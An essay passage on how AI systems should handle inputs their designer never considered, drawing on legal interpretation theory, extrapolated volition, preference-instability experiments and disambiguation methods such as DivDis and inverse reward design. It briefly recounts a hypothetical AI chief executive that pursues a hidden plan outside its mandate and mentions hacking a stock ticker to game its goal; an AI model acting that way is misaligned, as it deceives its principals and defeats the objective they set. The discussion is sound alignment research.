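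In *The Nature and Sources of the Law*, the American lawyer John Chipman Gray argued that most of the real difficulties in interpreting statutes arise when the legislature had no meaning on the point, because the question never occurred to it. Judges must then guess what it would have intended, although people usually describe their task as discovering what it did intend. Hart similarly complained that English courts often say they are only searching for the "intention of the legislature" when they are making a rule.

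Gray's remark may suggest that judges first look for a meaning and choose for themselves only when they find none. Francis Lieber, who introduced the distinction between interpretation and construction in 1839, held roughly this view. He thought construction was necessary only in special circumstances, such as a case the lawgiver hadn't foreseen. Klass (2020), in *Contracts, Constitutions, and Getting the Interpretation-Construction Distinction Right*, argues that construction is always necessary, because words have no legal effect until a legal rule gives them one. A clear contract can still be unenforceable because one party obtained it by fraud. Solum agrees that construction is always present, though people tend not to notice it when the meaning is clear.

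Klass's more important point is that the same words can have several kinds of meaning, so the law must specify which kind counts before anyone can say that interpretation can't settle a question. One of his examples is a contract for coal to be shipped in instalments, with a clause that cancelled any coal still unshipped when the agreement expired. The buyer wrongly refused deliveries, the seller stopped shipping, and the buyer then claimed that the clause released it from paying for its breach. Read literally, the clause did, but a New York court looked at the contract as a whole and decided that the clause was there to protect a seller who stopped deliveries after the buyer's breach.

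Courts must also choose what evidence to allow. In New York, if a written contract is complete and clear, courts generally won't consider outside evidence of what the parties intended. In California, judges may look at such evidence to see whether the words could have another meaning. The parties may have had a definite understanding that only the California court would discover. The same thing can happen at the park gate if a developer looks only at the training labels and ignores the designer's memo. Anyone about to conclude that the designer had no intent should first check whether they have excluded the evidence of it.

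Sometimes there is no intent to find. Klass notes that the parties to a contract may have no intent about some matters, such as the remedy for a breach. Courts then apply default terms, which are rules for filling gaps in a contract, and nobody needs to pretend that the parties secretly agreed to them.

Schauer's 2019 paper, *A Critical Examination of the Distinction between Interpretation and Construction*, raises a different objection. Schauer argues that interpretation of technical legal language can't come before any appeal to legal values, as it is supposed to, because a judge has to consider the law's values and goals to work out what an evaluative legal term means. A designer who tells a gate to refuse "unreasonable" vehicles creates a similar difficulty, since nobody can interpret the instruction without some view about what is reasonable. We can still ask whose view it is. If we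 use the designer's own values to understand the instruction, we are finding out what the designer wants, whereas supplying a value the designer doesn't have is a new choice.

### Leaving the choice to someone else

Hart describes how legal systems plan for choices that lawmakers can't sensibly make in advance. A legislature may require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and leave an administrative body to work out the details. Some rates clearly fail from the start, such as one that exploits the public's need for a vital service to make vast profits, or one so low that nobody would run the service. Between these extremes, Hart says, various compromises between many interests could be reasonable, and none is uniquely correct. The body may study the industry and hear arguments before it makes its rules, and the legislature can hold back penalties until those rules exist.

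In negligence law, people must judge what counts as reasonable care, and a court may later disagree. The standard can cover circumstances that no regulator could list, but someone may learn what it required only after breaking it. When courts treat these decisions as precedents, each one makes the standard more definite for later cases.

The alternative is to settle every case at the start by picking a few features of the clear cases and applying them rigidly. The rule "Refuse anything with a motor" gives an answer for every toy car, mower and wheelchair. Hart objects that this settles the issues "in the dark", before anyone knows what they are. A trained network also gives an answer for every such object, and it may be that no person picked the features it uses.

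Rigid rules still have advantages. In his 2008 paper, Schauer argues that a legal system may reasonably tolerate some bad results to keep judges, officials and police officers from changing a rule whenever they think they can improve it, since they might be wrong. Whether to let someone else fill the gaps therefore depends partly on how much we trust that person's judgment.

A decision can be final and still be wrong. Hart compares two games. In an ordinary game with an official scorer, the players can't overturn the scorer's rulings, but the scorer can still get the score wrong, because the scorer is supposed to apply a scoring rule. In a game Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer says it is, so the scorer can't be wrong.

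Suppose the park's designer gives the staff the final say over the gate. If they admit a bus, they go against what the designer wanted, even if nobody can overrule them, just as a scorer can misapply a rule. They have more freedom with toy cars, closer to "scorer's discretion", because the designer has no answer for them to get wrong. But they can still break a constraint that the designer did settle, such as the wish to treat toy cars and toy tractors alike.

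## What the designer would have said

If the designer has no answer about toy cars, the park's staff can't get it wrong. But someone could object that the designer does have an answer, the one they would have given if asked. This is the most promising way to fill gaps in intent because the designer need not have already decided about toys. It also fits the case of the frozen mango, which the shopper had never considered but judged at once. A more ambitious version uses the answer the designer would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over.

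### If someone had asked

If a parent had called the designer to ask whether a four-year-old could bring a toy car to the park, the designer would have said yes. If a walker who dislikes noise had called to ask whether the gate would let in vehicles with small motors, the designer would have said no. Both are ordinary ways to raise the question of the toy car, and they get opposite answers.

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the two standard theories of sentences like "if someone had asked, the designer would have let the toy car in." Both theories compare possible situations, called possible worlds, by how closely they resemble the actual one. For Stalnaker, the sentence is true if the designer lets the toy car in at the single closest world where someone asks. For Lewis, roughly, the designer must let it in at all the closest such worlds.

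The theories differ when several worlds tie for closest. The composer Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? Neither change seems smaller than the other. On Lewis's theory, both answers are false. On Stalnaker's theory, neither answer is true or false, because nothing determines which world is closest.

The phone calls can tie in the same way. Lewis would then say that the designer might have let the toy car in and might have kept it out, but that "they would have let it in" and "they would have kept it out" are both false. Stalnaker would say that neither sentence is true or false. A developer doesn't need to choose between the theories, because neither provides an answer to copy.

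The silent electric car is different because the designer would say to keep it out however someone phrased the question. The conditional is therefore true on both theories. So what the designer would have said can extend intent to inputs nobody considered, as long as the answer doesn't depend on the phrasing.

A developer could try to remove the tie by settling the question's wording in advance. If a questionnaire is ready to send, the closest worlds are probably those in which the designer receives it. But whoever wrote the questionnaire may then have unknowingly determined the answer. And if the designer's reply to a fixed wording is a matter of chance, nothing makes it true that they would have given a particular reply, just as nothing makes it true that an untossed coin would have landed heads.

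Even when it is true that the designer would have given a particular answer about toy cars, the question can create the wish that the designer then reports. Similarly, a guest who is offered a biscuit may only then begin to want one. It was already true that the guest would accept, but the guest didn't have an unsatisfied wish for a biscuit. De Font-Reaulx's definition of a value avoids this problem because it counts how someone would judge an outcome, but it doesn't help if there is no one way the designer would judge toy cars.

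### After learning the facts and thinking it over

Reflection might break the tie, since a designer who thought about both phone calls together could decide which consideration mattered more. The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

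The proposal is that a very powerful AI system should act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humankind. Yudkowsky describes this as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The system should act only where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree strongly enough. A park gate needs only the part that concerns a single person, and Yudkowsky names three ways in which that extrapolation can become unreliable:

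- Spread: the extrapolated wish is unpredictable, random or too hard to compute.
- Muddle: the wish contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.
- Distance: it would be hard to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Spread includes both cases where an answer exists but can't be found and cases where no answer exists. In Yudkowsky's example, someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty may come from facts nobody knows or a calculation nobody can finish, in which case there is an answer. But if it comes from quantum randomness, nothing about the person today determines what they will want. A developer who sees only the 30% figure can't tell which case applies.

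Yudkowsky doesn't assume that reflection answers every question. He thinks different possible future Freds would probably design different AI systems. When there is too much spread and muddle, his proposed system "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises more basic difficulties. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because the person would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealizing process, such as gaining full information. He is writing about what people should value, but the difficulties also apply to what a designer wants a machine to do.

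Fred's case is easy because he has a clear goal and one false belief. Carlsmith compares this with a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot. We could make the robot cleverer and check that the slot still contained the same words. People don't seem to have such a slot. Their beliefs, wishes and habits are tangled together, and the idealizing process is supposed to turn them into definite values. So we have no independent record we could use to check whether the process kept someone's values or replaced them.

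One of Carlsmith's examples is an altruist who learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it, the altruist may regard the change as brainwashing, but afterwards he would regard it as insight. The result of ideal reflection therefore depends on whether it includes reading the novel.

A requirement of full information would include the novel along with everything else. Carlsmith doubts that this helps. A mind that knew everything would be very unlike his own, and he imagines it with a brain the size of a galaxy. If it recommended a world he couldn't understand, he wouldn't know whether it had seen something precious or had become an alien.

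The person could choose the process of reflection instead, but people can be undecided or mistaken about how to reflect. Asking which process they would choose after ideal reflection is circular. It also isn't enough that the person endorses the process afterward, because a brainwashed person could be grateful for the brainwashing. Any limit on the reflection seems arbitrary too. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, we can ask why it wasn't a hundred copies or a billion years.

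A reader of the essay suggested taking small steps, with each improved version of the person approving the next. This avoids the leap to a galaxy-sized mind. The reader conceded that even simple steps involve value judgments, because different processes could balance a person's conflicting desires differently.

The choice of process would matter much less if all the reasonable ones gave the same answer. Carlsmith thinks they might but sees reasons for doubt. The books someone reads, the people they meet and the order in which this happens shape what they come to value, and longer reflection might preserve those differences. Nobody has run such a process to the end, so we don't know whether the answers would agree.

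Partial convergence would still be useful. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible ideal version of himself would devote his resources to eating bricks, even if those versions disagreed about much else. If we count the result of each reasonable process as an admissible completion, the inputs on which all the results agree are settled. For the gate, the results would presumably all keep out buses and silent electric cars. But a designer who started with a week in a playground might end up letting toy cars in, while one who started with a week among elderly walkers might not.

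Even if every reasonable process of reflection led to the same answer, that answer could differ from what the designer intends now. Suppose every such process would convince the designer that the town shouldn't have a gate. The designer still wants a working gate today, so an engineer who removed it would go against that intent. Gabriel calls the result of reflection an informed preference. It may be a better guide to action than present intent, but it is a different target. Carlsmith concludes that where a person's values are still open, the person has to create them by choosing, and can't discover them by consulting a hypothetical self.

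### Noise or an unsettled view

Both versions of the proposal depend on how much people's answers really vary with how a question is asked. Variation alone is weak evidence of an unsettled view, because someone with a settled view can misread a question or press the wrong button. Two checks help separate such noise from an unsettled view.

One way to reduce the noise in a designer's answers is to ask the same question many times and take the majority answer. Suppose a designer wants toy cars kept out but gives the wrong answer 14% of the time, independently on each occasion. The majority of three answers is wrong about 5% of the time, and the majority of nine about 0.4% of the time.

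Another designer might admit toy cars 80% of the time when the question mentions children and 30% of the time when it mentions motors. Asking more often makes the estimates of both percentages more precise but doesn't narrow the gap between them. If the two wordings are equally common, the designer admits toy cars 55% of the time overall. If three quarters of the questions mention motors, the figure is 42.5%, so the majority answer changes from admitting toy cars to excluding them, even though only the mix of questions is different.

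The second check is to show the designer both answers and ask which one they stand by. Someone who pressed the wrong button will disown that answer. Someone with an unsettled view may find each answer reasonable for the question that prompted it. The two checks have four possible results:

| | Answers vary at random | Answers follow the wording |
|---|---|---|
| **The person disowns one answer** | Noise around a settled view | A settled view that some wordings distort |
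| **The person endorses each answer** | Indifference or a near tie | An unsettled view |

These explanations are the most likely ones, but they aren't proven. One wording may include a relevant fact that another leaves out, such as that the driver is four years old. A designer may also decide on an answer when first asked, then remember and repeat it, so stable answers don't show that the designer held the view before the first question. Endorsing an answer is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it, and a hidden preference remains formally possible.

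### Questions in a different order

A survey of Americans from around 1950 is a striking case of answers that follow the presentation. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, a blog post by Armstrong, gives the figures:

| Order of questions | Communist journalists may report freely from the US | American journalists may report freely from the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists first | 36% agreed | 66% agreed |
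| American journalists first | 90% agreed for the Americans, then 73% for the communists | |

Agreement that communist journalists could report freely was 36% when that question came first and 73% when it came second. Each person saw only one order, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37% of people, the gap between the two figures, would have answered differently in the other order. A larger survey would only have measured that gap more precisely.

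The survey lacks the second check, because nobody offered respondents the chance to revise their answers. People who had just demanded access for American journalists may have felt that fairness required the same for communist ones. Some of those who heard the questions in the other order might have changed their first answer if they could, which would mean it was a mistake that further thought corrected. We can't tell from the figures how many would have done so.

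In work published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied whether expertise protects people from order effects by giving professional philosophers moral puzzles in different orders. In one puzzle, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another version, the only way to stop it is to push someone into its path. The order influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, and it influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

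A follow-up in 2015 found that a brief pause to consider other versions of a case didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who reported having had a stable opinion beforehand were no less susceptible. This is evidence against relying on people's reports that their views are settled, and against expecting a moment's reflection to settle them. It doesn't show what months of reflection would do. Most philosophers would presumably agree that question order is a bad reason for a moral verdict, but they still might not know which of the two verdicts to give up.

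### The same question on another day

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions up to ten times in two weeks. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of the pairs appeared in every session with the patients and their details rearranged. The first study analysed 19 people and the second 52.

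In one pair from the second study, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the operation. Participants as a group chose A 52.9% of the time, but individuals were much more consistent. On average, each person chose the patient they usually preferred 86.4% of the time, where the lowest possible score is 50%. The averages for the other two controversial pairs were 85.8% and 87.9%, and those for three easy pairs were at least 99%.

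Most of these people could have had a settled view and made occasional slips, but carelessness probably didn't cause them. For the pair above, people took 13.7 seconds on average to give an answer that went against their usual choice, and 9.1 seconds otherwise. A window also asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so they rarely saw an answer as a mistake when they gave it. This check is weaker than a proper review because the window didn't remind them that they had chosen the other patient on another day.

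Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave each feature and used the weights to score the patients. People changed their answers more when the two scores were close. An unsettled ranking would produce this pattern, but so would noise around a settled one, since a small disturbance can reverse a close decision. The researchers mention indifference as another explanation. Someone who doesn't mind which patient gets the kidney can choose differently each day without changing their view.

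The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, predictions from models of the same person matched 79.6% of the time, only a little more than the 73.4% for models of different people. For models trained on answers from a fixed rule, the figure was 88.6%. The researchers see this as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the fixed rule's answers contained no errors, so some of the difference could be ordinary noise in people's answers.

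*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of replies from AI systems, then compare the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Mild preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on comparisons in which people had called one reply much better. The result shows that a single mild preference is poor evidence of what someone wants, but the study was small and did not vary the wording, so it cannot explain the inconsistency.

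People can be more consistent when they describe replies than when they choose between them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two replies were, then rate some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The sample is tiny, but giving exactly the same rating is a stricter test than choosing the same reply twice. The result suggests that inattention alone doesn't explain unstable preferences.

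*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tries to classify cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, where one person gave different scores to an identical reply. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The categories include genuine preferences, preferences that people construct while answering, artifacts of measurement, and non-attitudes, where there is no real opinion behind the rating. The researchers classified 31.8% of the cases as constructed preferences and only one case as a genuine preference. These figures describe ratings already known to conflict, so they don't show how common such conflicts are. Two scores from one person also aren't enough to distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference, so that classification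 depends partly on the researchers' judgment.

Changing the wording of a question is the more direct test. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which three groups compared short sequences of behavior, each group answering a different question. One question steered people towards the total reward in each sequence, another towards how far the behavior fell short of the best possible, and the third was neutral. According to a later paper by Wenbin Wu, simple changes of wording or display shifted people's preferences. Their views may still have been settled, because the two steering questions are about different things and someone can have a definite answer to each.

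### Defending an answer one didn't give

Experiments on choice blindness cast doubt on the review check's assumption that people endorse an answer because it expresses their view. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen picture for the other one. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and that many gave detailed reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In a later version about moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

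Wu tried the same trick on 50 people who compared replies from AI systems. Each person made 20 comparisons. After four of them, Wu showed the person the rejected reply, labeled as the selected one, and asked for a reason. Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One person had chosen a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the person praised it as "specific and accurate".

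That example is less typical than one might think from the headline figure. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped reply. Another 34.5% described the reply the person had actually chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". Many participants may have remembered their choice and not read the new text closely. The page also never showed the two replies together, so the swap was easy to miss. Language models did the initial sorting, which adds some uncertainty to these percentages.

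So accepting an answer, and even arguing for it, is weak evidence of a settled view, though the experiment doesn't show that 91% of the original choices had no view behind them. A better review would show people both answers side by side, without saying which one they gave, and then repeat this with the order reversed. If their final verdicts still depended on the order, an unsettled view would become the more likely explanation. None of the experiments described here did this.

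The cases where people waver can matter a lot for training. Wu took a large set of human comparisons and reversed 30% of the labels before training a small reward model, a network that learns to predict which reply people prefer. The model's preference changed on 23% of test pairs when the reversed labels came from the clearest comparisons, and on 40% when they came from the closest. Boerstler and colleagues similarly note, in the context of kidney allocation, that close calls tell us the most about where someone draws the line but are also where people's answers are least stable.

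### Values that are underdefined but not undefined

Armstrong supposes that a few respondents to the survey about journalists had firm views about press freedom or national security, while most had mild attachments to both and the first question made one of them more salient. He draws the strong conclusion that it is a mistake to ask what these people's real values are, like asking whether Argentina "really" won the 1986 World Cup. One reader replied that the World Cup question has a straightforward answer.

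The survey supports Armstrong's view of many respondents, but can't establish that view for any one respondent without a review of their answers. His better argument is about issues that don't exist yet. Just as people in the age of Richard the Lionheart had no view about reforming medical lawsuits, we have no view about many disputes of the distant future. When such an issue arises, people will fit it into one of their moral frameworks. Often more than one framework will fit, and mood or group loyalty may decide which they use.

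*Defining the ways human values are messy* (Armstrong, 2018) distinguishes underdefined values from contradictory, changeable and manipulable ones. A person's values are underdefined if they have no strong opinion and their answer varies greatly with the phrasing of the question, and contradictory if they have firm opinions that conflict. The line between these two is not sharp, because underdefined values become contradictory as the opinions behind them grow firmer. Values are changeable if experience or social pressure shifts them, and manipulable if someone can push them in a chosen direction.

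One reader attributed uncertain preferences to people's inability to foresee consequences, and argued that our preferences would become much more certain if we could live with each option for a while. This is plausible for some choices. The park's designer could allow toy cars one summer, ban them the next, and compare. But the designer would also gain a new attitude, perhaps affection for the children or irritation at them, and that attitude might depend on which summer came first. The experiment would produce an answer without showing that the designer had held it beforehand.

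Someone still has to choose how to resolve underdefined values, and Armstrong points out that this choice also expresses values. When asked whether a person's drunken behavior reveals their true values, he replies, "do you want it to?" Carlsmith's problem also applies here, since the person may have no settled view about whether they want it to.

Armstrong takes a middle position, in which not every answer is acceptable. *Beyond the human training distribution* illustrates this with an AI chief executive whose developers trained it to raise a company's share price. The AI instead decides to make partly sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. Everything that follows is part of its plan. The public objects, the government bans further production and the company closes, which leaves the shareholders with the only such bears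 in the world. They enjoy the prestige, and the bears are good listeners and skilled at running their owners' social media accounts.

The story raises two questions. The first is whether the shareholders value the bears more than the shares they lost. This question is unexpected but fairly ordinary, and we could try to answer it by estimating the bears' value. The second is whether it is acceptable to make the bears. Armstrong says he would want to know more about whether they can suffer, and that he could decide either way. His verdict might depend on whether he first compared them to pets or to servants.

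Armstrong describes such values as underdefined but not undefined. People's extrapolations to new cases are contingent, but he thinks they are seldom senseless, at least when people have to act on them. Hardly anyone would conclude that the chief executive should hack the stock ticker to display a high price. In the terms used for the gate, several verdicts on the bears are admissible, but hacking the ticker isn't. Armstrong believes that AI systems need the same skill, and concept extrapolation is meant to provide it. His claim that people's extrapolations are seldom senseless is modest, since he admits that people sometimes extrapolate into evil.

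The researcher Wei Dai took a bleaker view in an online exchange. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. He suggested that our values probably "make sense" only in a small region of possible situations and are more or less random outside it. If so, an AI system would be wrong to treat our random judgments there as what we really want.

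One participant asked how a person's values could be wrong about anything, since there is no other standard to compare them with. This participant also expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai answered that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood seems to have a better claim on us than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and he thought a random extrapolation was more like the cosmic ray case.

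On reflection, Dai also partly accepted the point about alien situations. Our values apply to our mental picture of a situation, so if we can't form a picture, we can't evaluate the situation. This is closer to indeterminate intent than to indifference, because someone who can't understand two options hasn't accepted both.

Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that people can often tell when a case is strange and reason about it explicitly, and that such reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai replied that explicit reasoning can also fail, because people can find a bad argument extremely persuasive.

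Armstrong and Dai agree that an answer about a sufficiently strange case may not reveal any value held beforehand. They disagree about how bad such answers are likely to be. The experiments on kidneys and chatbot replies can't settle this, because their questions are all fairly familiar. Armstrong's confidence is based on plans that people have had to carry out, which also cover a narrow range. Letting the toy car in and keeping it out are both sensible, so the disagreement matters little there. It matters more for a powerful AI system choosing among plans that no person understands. Dai also feared that a cautious system might be unable to act in that situation.

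## Methods that search for an answer the designer already has

When the training data leave several answers open, developers usually look for further evidence of what the designer wants. A disambiguation method uses that evidence to choose among the functions that fit the training data. The main methods could all handle the silent electric car, which it would be a mistake to let in. Neither output would be a mistake for the toy car, but the same methods still return one, and it looks no different from their other answers.

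### Training models to disagree

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn describe a method called DivDis. Suppose every training photograph shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A network could label them all correctly by looking at either the animal or the background. DivDis trains one network with two or more heads, which are separate final parts that each produce a label. Every head is trained to label the training photographs correctly, but the heads are also trained to label differently from each other on unlabelled photographs from a new setting. One head may learn to recognise animals and another backgrounds. A person then labels a photograph of a cow in a desert, and the developer keeps the head that gives the same label.

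DivDis makes the heads' labels close to statistically independent, so that knowing one head's label is little help in guessing another's. Requiring only disagreement would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite label to another would disagree with it everywhere while relying on the same features. DivDis then ranks the unlabelled photographs by how far the heads' predictions differ, requests labels for the top few, and keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them.

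Lee and colleagues tested DivDis in 2022 on photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. DivDis classified 82.4% of photographs correctly in its worst test group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of separately trained networks. With four labels from the new setting, it beat two methods that had 128 labels. It also detected tumours in images from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best of five alternatives. On photographs of faces, a rival method reached 81.1% in its worst group when researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6% without them. DivDis reached 55.0% in both cases.

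These tasks all have known correct answers. A duck is a waterbird whatever is behind it, so a head that follows the background is wrong, and one labelled image of a duck on a lawn can show this. At the park, DivDis could train a motor head and a weight head, and it would rank the toy car near the top of the cases to label. Whatever the designer replied, one head would match and the developer would keep it. If the reply was "refuse", the motor head would also refuse electric bicycles, which weigh about 25 kg and which nobody had asked about.

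### Extrapolating a concept

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to rewards in 2023. Their remedy for the problem in *CoinRun* is ACE, a proprietary algorithm for concept extrapolation, which means safely extending the concepts an agent learned in training to new environments.

After ordinary training, the ACE agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. ACE compared what the agent saw with situations that had and hadn't earned reward in training, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can then look at a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and pick one, which gives the agent a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version needed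 no human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. It collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels, about half the improvement achieved with a human choice.

Someone who picked the picture of the right-hand wall would have been mistaken, because the game's designers wanted the coin. Armstrong also hopes to extend concepts to much stranger cases, such as the partly sentient teddy bears. For those cases, he draws a distinction like the one between unidentified and indeterminate intent. Some preferences are genuine but people haven't expressed them in enough detail, and more feedback can solve that. Others are fundamentally underdefined, and he says that asking for feedback isn't enough for these, so a system needs a way to resolve the ambiguity. The *CoinRun* result is evidence only about preferences people haven't fully expressed.

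### Choosing what to ask

ACE needs only one answer because it has only two candidates. Active learning is the study of which questions to ask when there are many candidates. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes one family of learners that ask only about inputs on which the surviving candidates disagree. In the notation used for the park gate, these are the inputs for which *V*(*x*) contains more than one output, so these learners would ask about both the electric car and the toy car.

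In this theory, the disagreement coefficient measures how useful such questions are. We take all hypotheses that differ from the target *h*\* on at most a fraction *r* of inputs, find the fraction of inputs on which at least two of them disagree, and divide by *r*. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all *r* above a chosen error level. For example, if the hypotheses within 1% of the target disagree on 5% of inputs, the ratio is 5. The definition requires a single target, but a designer who is undecided about toys has several admissible completions, and the theory has no rule for choosing which one to use as *h*\*.

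Research on preferences often makes the same assumption. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defines preference elicitation as the systematic retrieval of initially unknown preferences, often by adapting each question to earlier answers. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) combines this approach with a language model that talks to the user. In simulated conversations about investment portfolios, the system quickly reduced regret, the gap between what it recommended and the best available option. To calculate regret, an experimenter has to know which option is best for the user, so a simulated investor needs preferences before the conversation begins, though a real investor may not have them.

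Language models often answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, they nearly always answered it. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and supplying relevant passages made them ask less. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates may not hold for the models of late 2026.

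Someone who has just watched the 1982 film probably means the Annie in that film, so naming the actress from 2014 would be a mistake. Another question in the set was where fighting happened in the First World War. The person might want a continent, a front or a single battle, or might not have thought about how much detail they wanted. The dataset lists the possible readings of each question but not which one the person meant, so it can't be used to tell people who had a specific reading in mind from people who hadn't decided.

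The same problem affects the signals used to decide when a model should ask for clarification. *CLAIM* (2026) uses the observation that different language models give similar answers to a clear request and divergent answers to an ambiguous one. This is a sensible way to detect ambiguity, but the models would diverge just as much if the user had no particular reading in mind. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has a model present several interpretations, each with an answer, and compares this with a system that asks an open question first. A simulated user then gives all the possible replies to that question. Such a simulation can test whether a question separates the readings, but not whether a real user had one in mind before being asked.

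*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) rejects the idea of retrieval, arguing that people rarely have existing preferences about new contexts and instead form them by reflecting. It therefore uses a dialogue to help users work out what they want. This fits the toy car example better, but the result is harder to check because there may be no earlier preference to compare it with.

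Treating every reply as a report of an existing view can change what a system learns. In one dataset studied in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper also cites an old survey finding that the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". If a gate's designer can reply only "admit" or "refuse", the gate cannot learn that the designer is undecided.

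### A probability distribution over one true reward

A system can assign a probability to every candidate instead of selecting one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed this for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only in places with grass and dirt, and her reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that optimizes this reward as written will drive through lava when it encounters it.

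Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about a true reward, *r*\*. The robot assumes that Alice was likely to write a particular reward to the extent that it led to good behavior, by the standard of *r*\*, in the places she had in mind. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, this gives

*P*(*w* | written reward) ∝ exp(β *w* · φ) *P*(*w*) / *Z*(*w*)

Here *w* is a candidate set of true weights, φ counts the features the robot meets in training if it follows the written reward, and β is larger when Alice is better at designing rewards. *Z*(*w*) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Since there was no lava in training, changing the weight on lava changes neither the exponential nor *Z*(*w*). The written reward therefore doesn't change the robot's probabilities for different lava weights.

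Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −100 or +100, and each step subtracts 1 from the score. The direct route takes 5 steps, one of them across lava, and the detour takes 9. If the robot averages the two candidate weights, the lava adds 0, so the direct route scores −5, the detour scores −9, and the robot crosses the lava. If it compares worst cases instead, the direct route scores −105 and the detour still scores −9, so it takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their inference with this kind of caution, and in their simulated world the robot avoided lava that its designer had never mentioned.

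Later researchers kept the assumption that a true reward exists. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) state that the designer knows it implicitly. The second lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as evidence about the true one. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still infers a distribution over a true reward and plans cautiously.

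The assumption is reasonable for lava, because Alice doesn't want her robot to melt. But suppose the robot reaches a shallow puddle, and Alice has never considered whether she minds a muddy robot. The same calculation gives equal probabilities to a penalty and a bonus. Those probabilities describe the robot's ignorance of what Alice wants when it reaches lava, but at the puddle they wrongly imply that one of the two candidates is correct.

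An assistance game extends this approach from one written reward to a continuing interaction. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a game in which a human and an assistant act to optimise a shared reward. The idea dates to at least 2016, but earlier experiments mostly used small grids with about ten reward parameters or fewer. *AssistanceZero* scaled it up to building in Minecraft. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. Only the person knows the goal shape, θ\*, and the robot updates the probability of each possible goal after every move.

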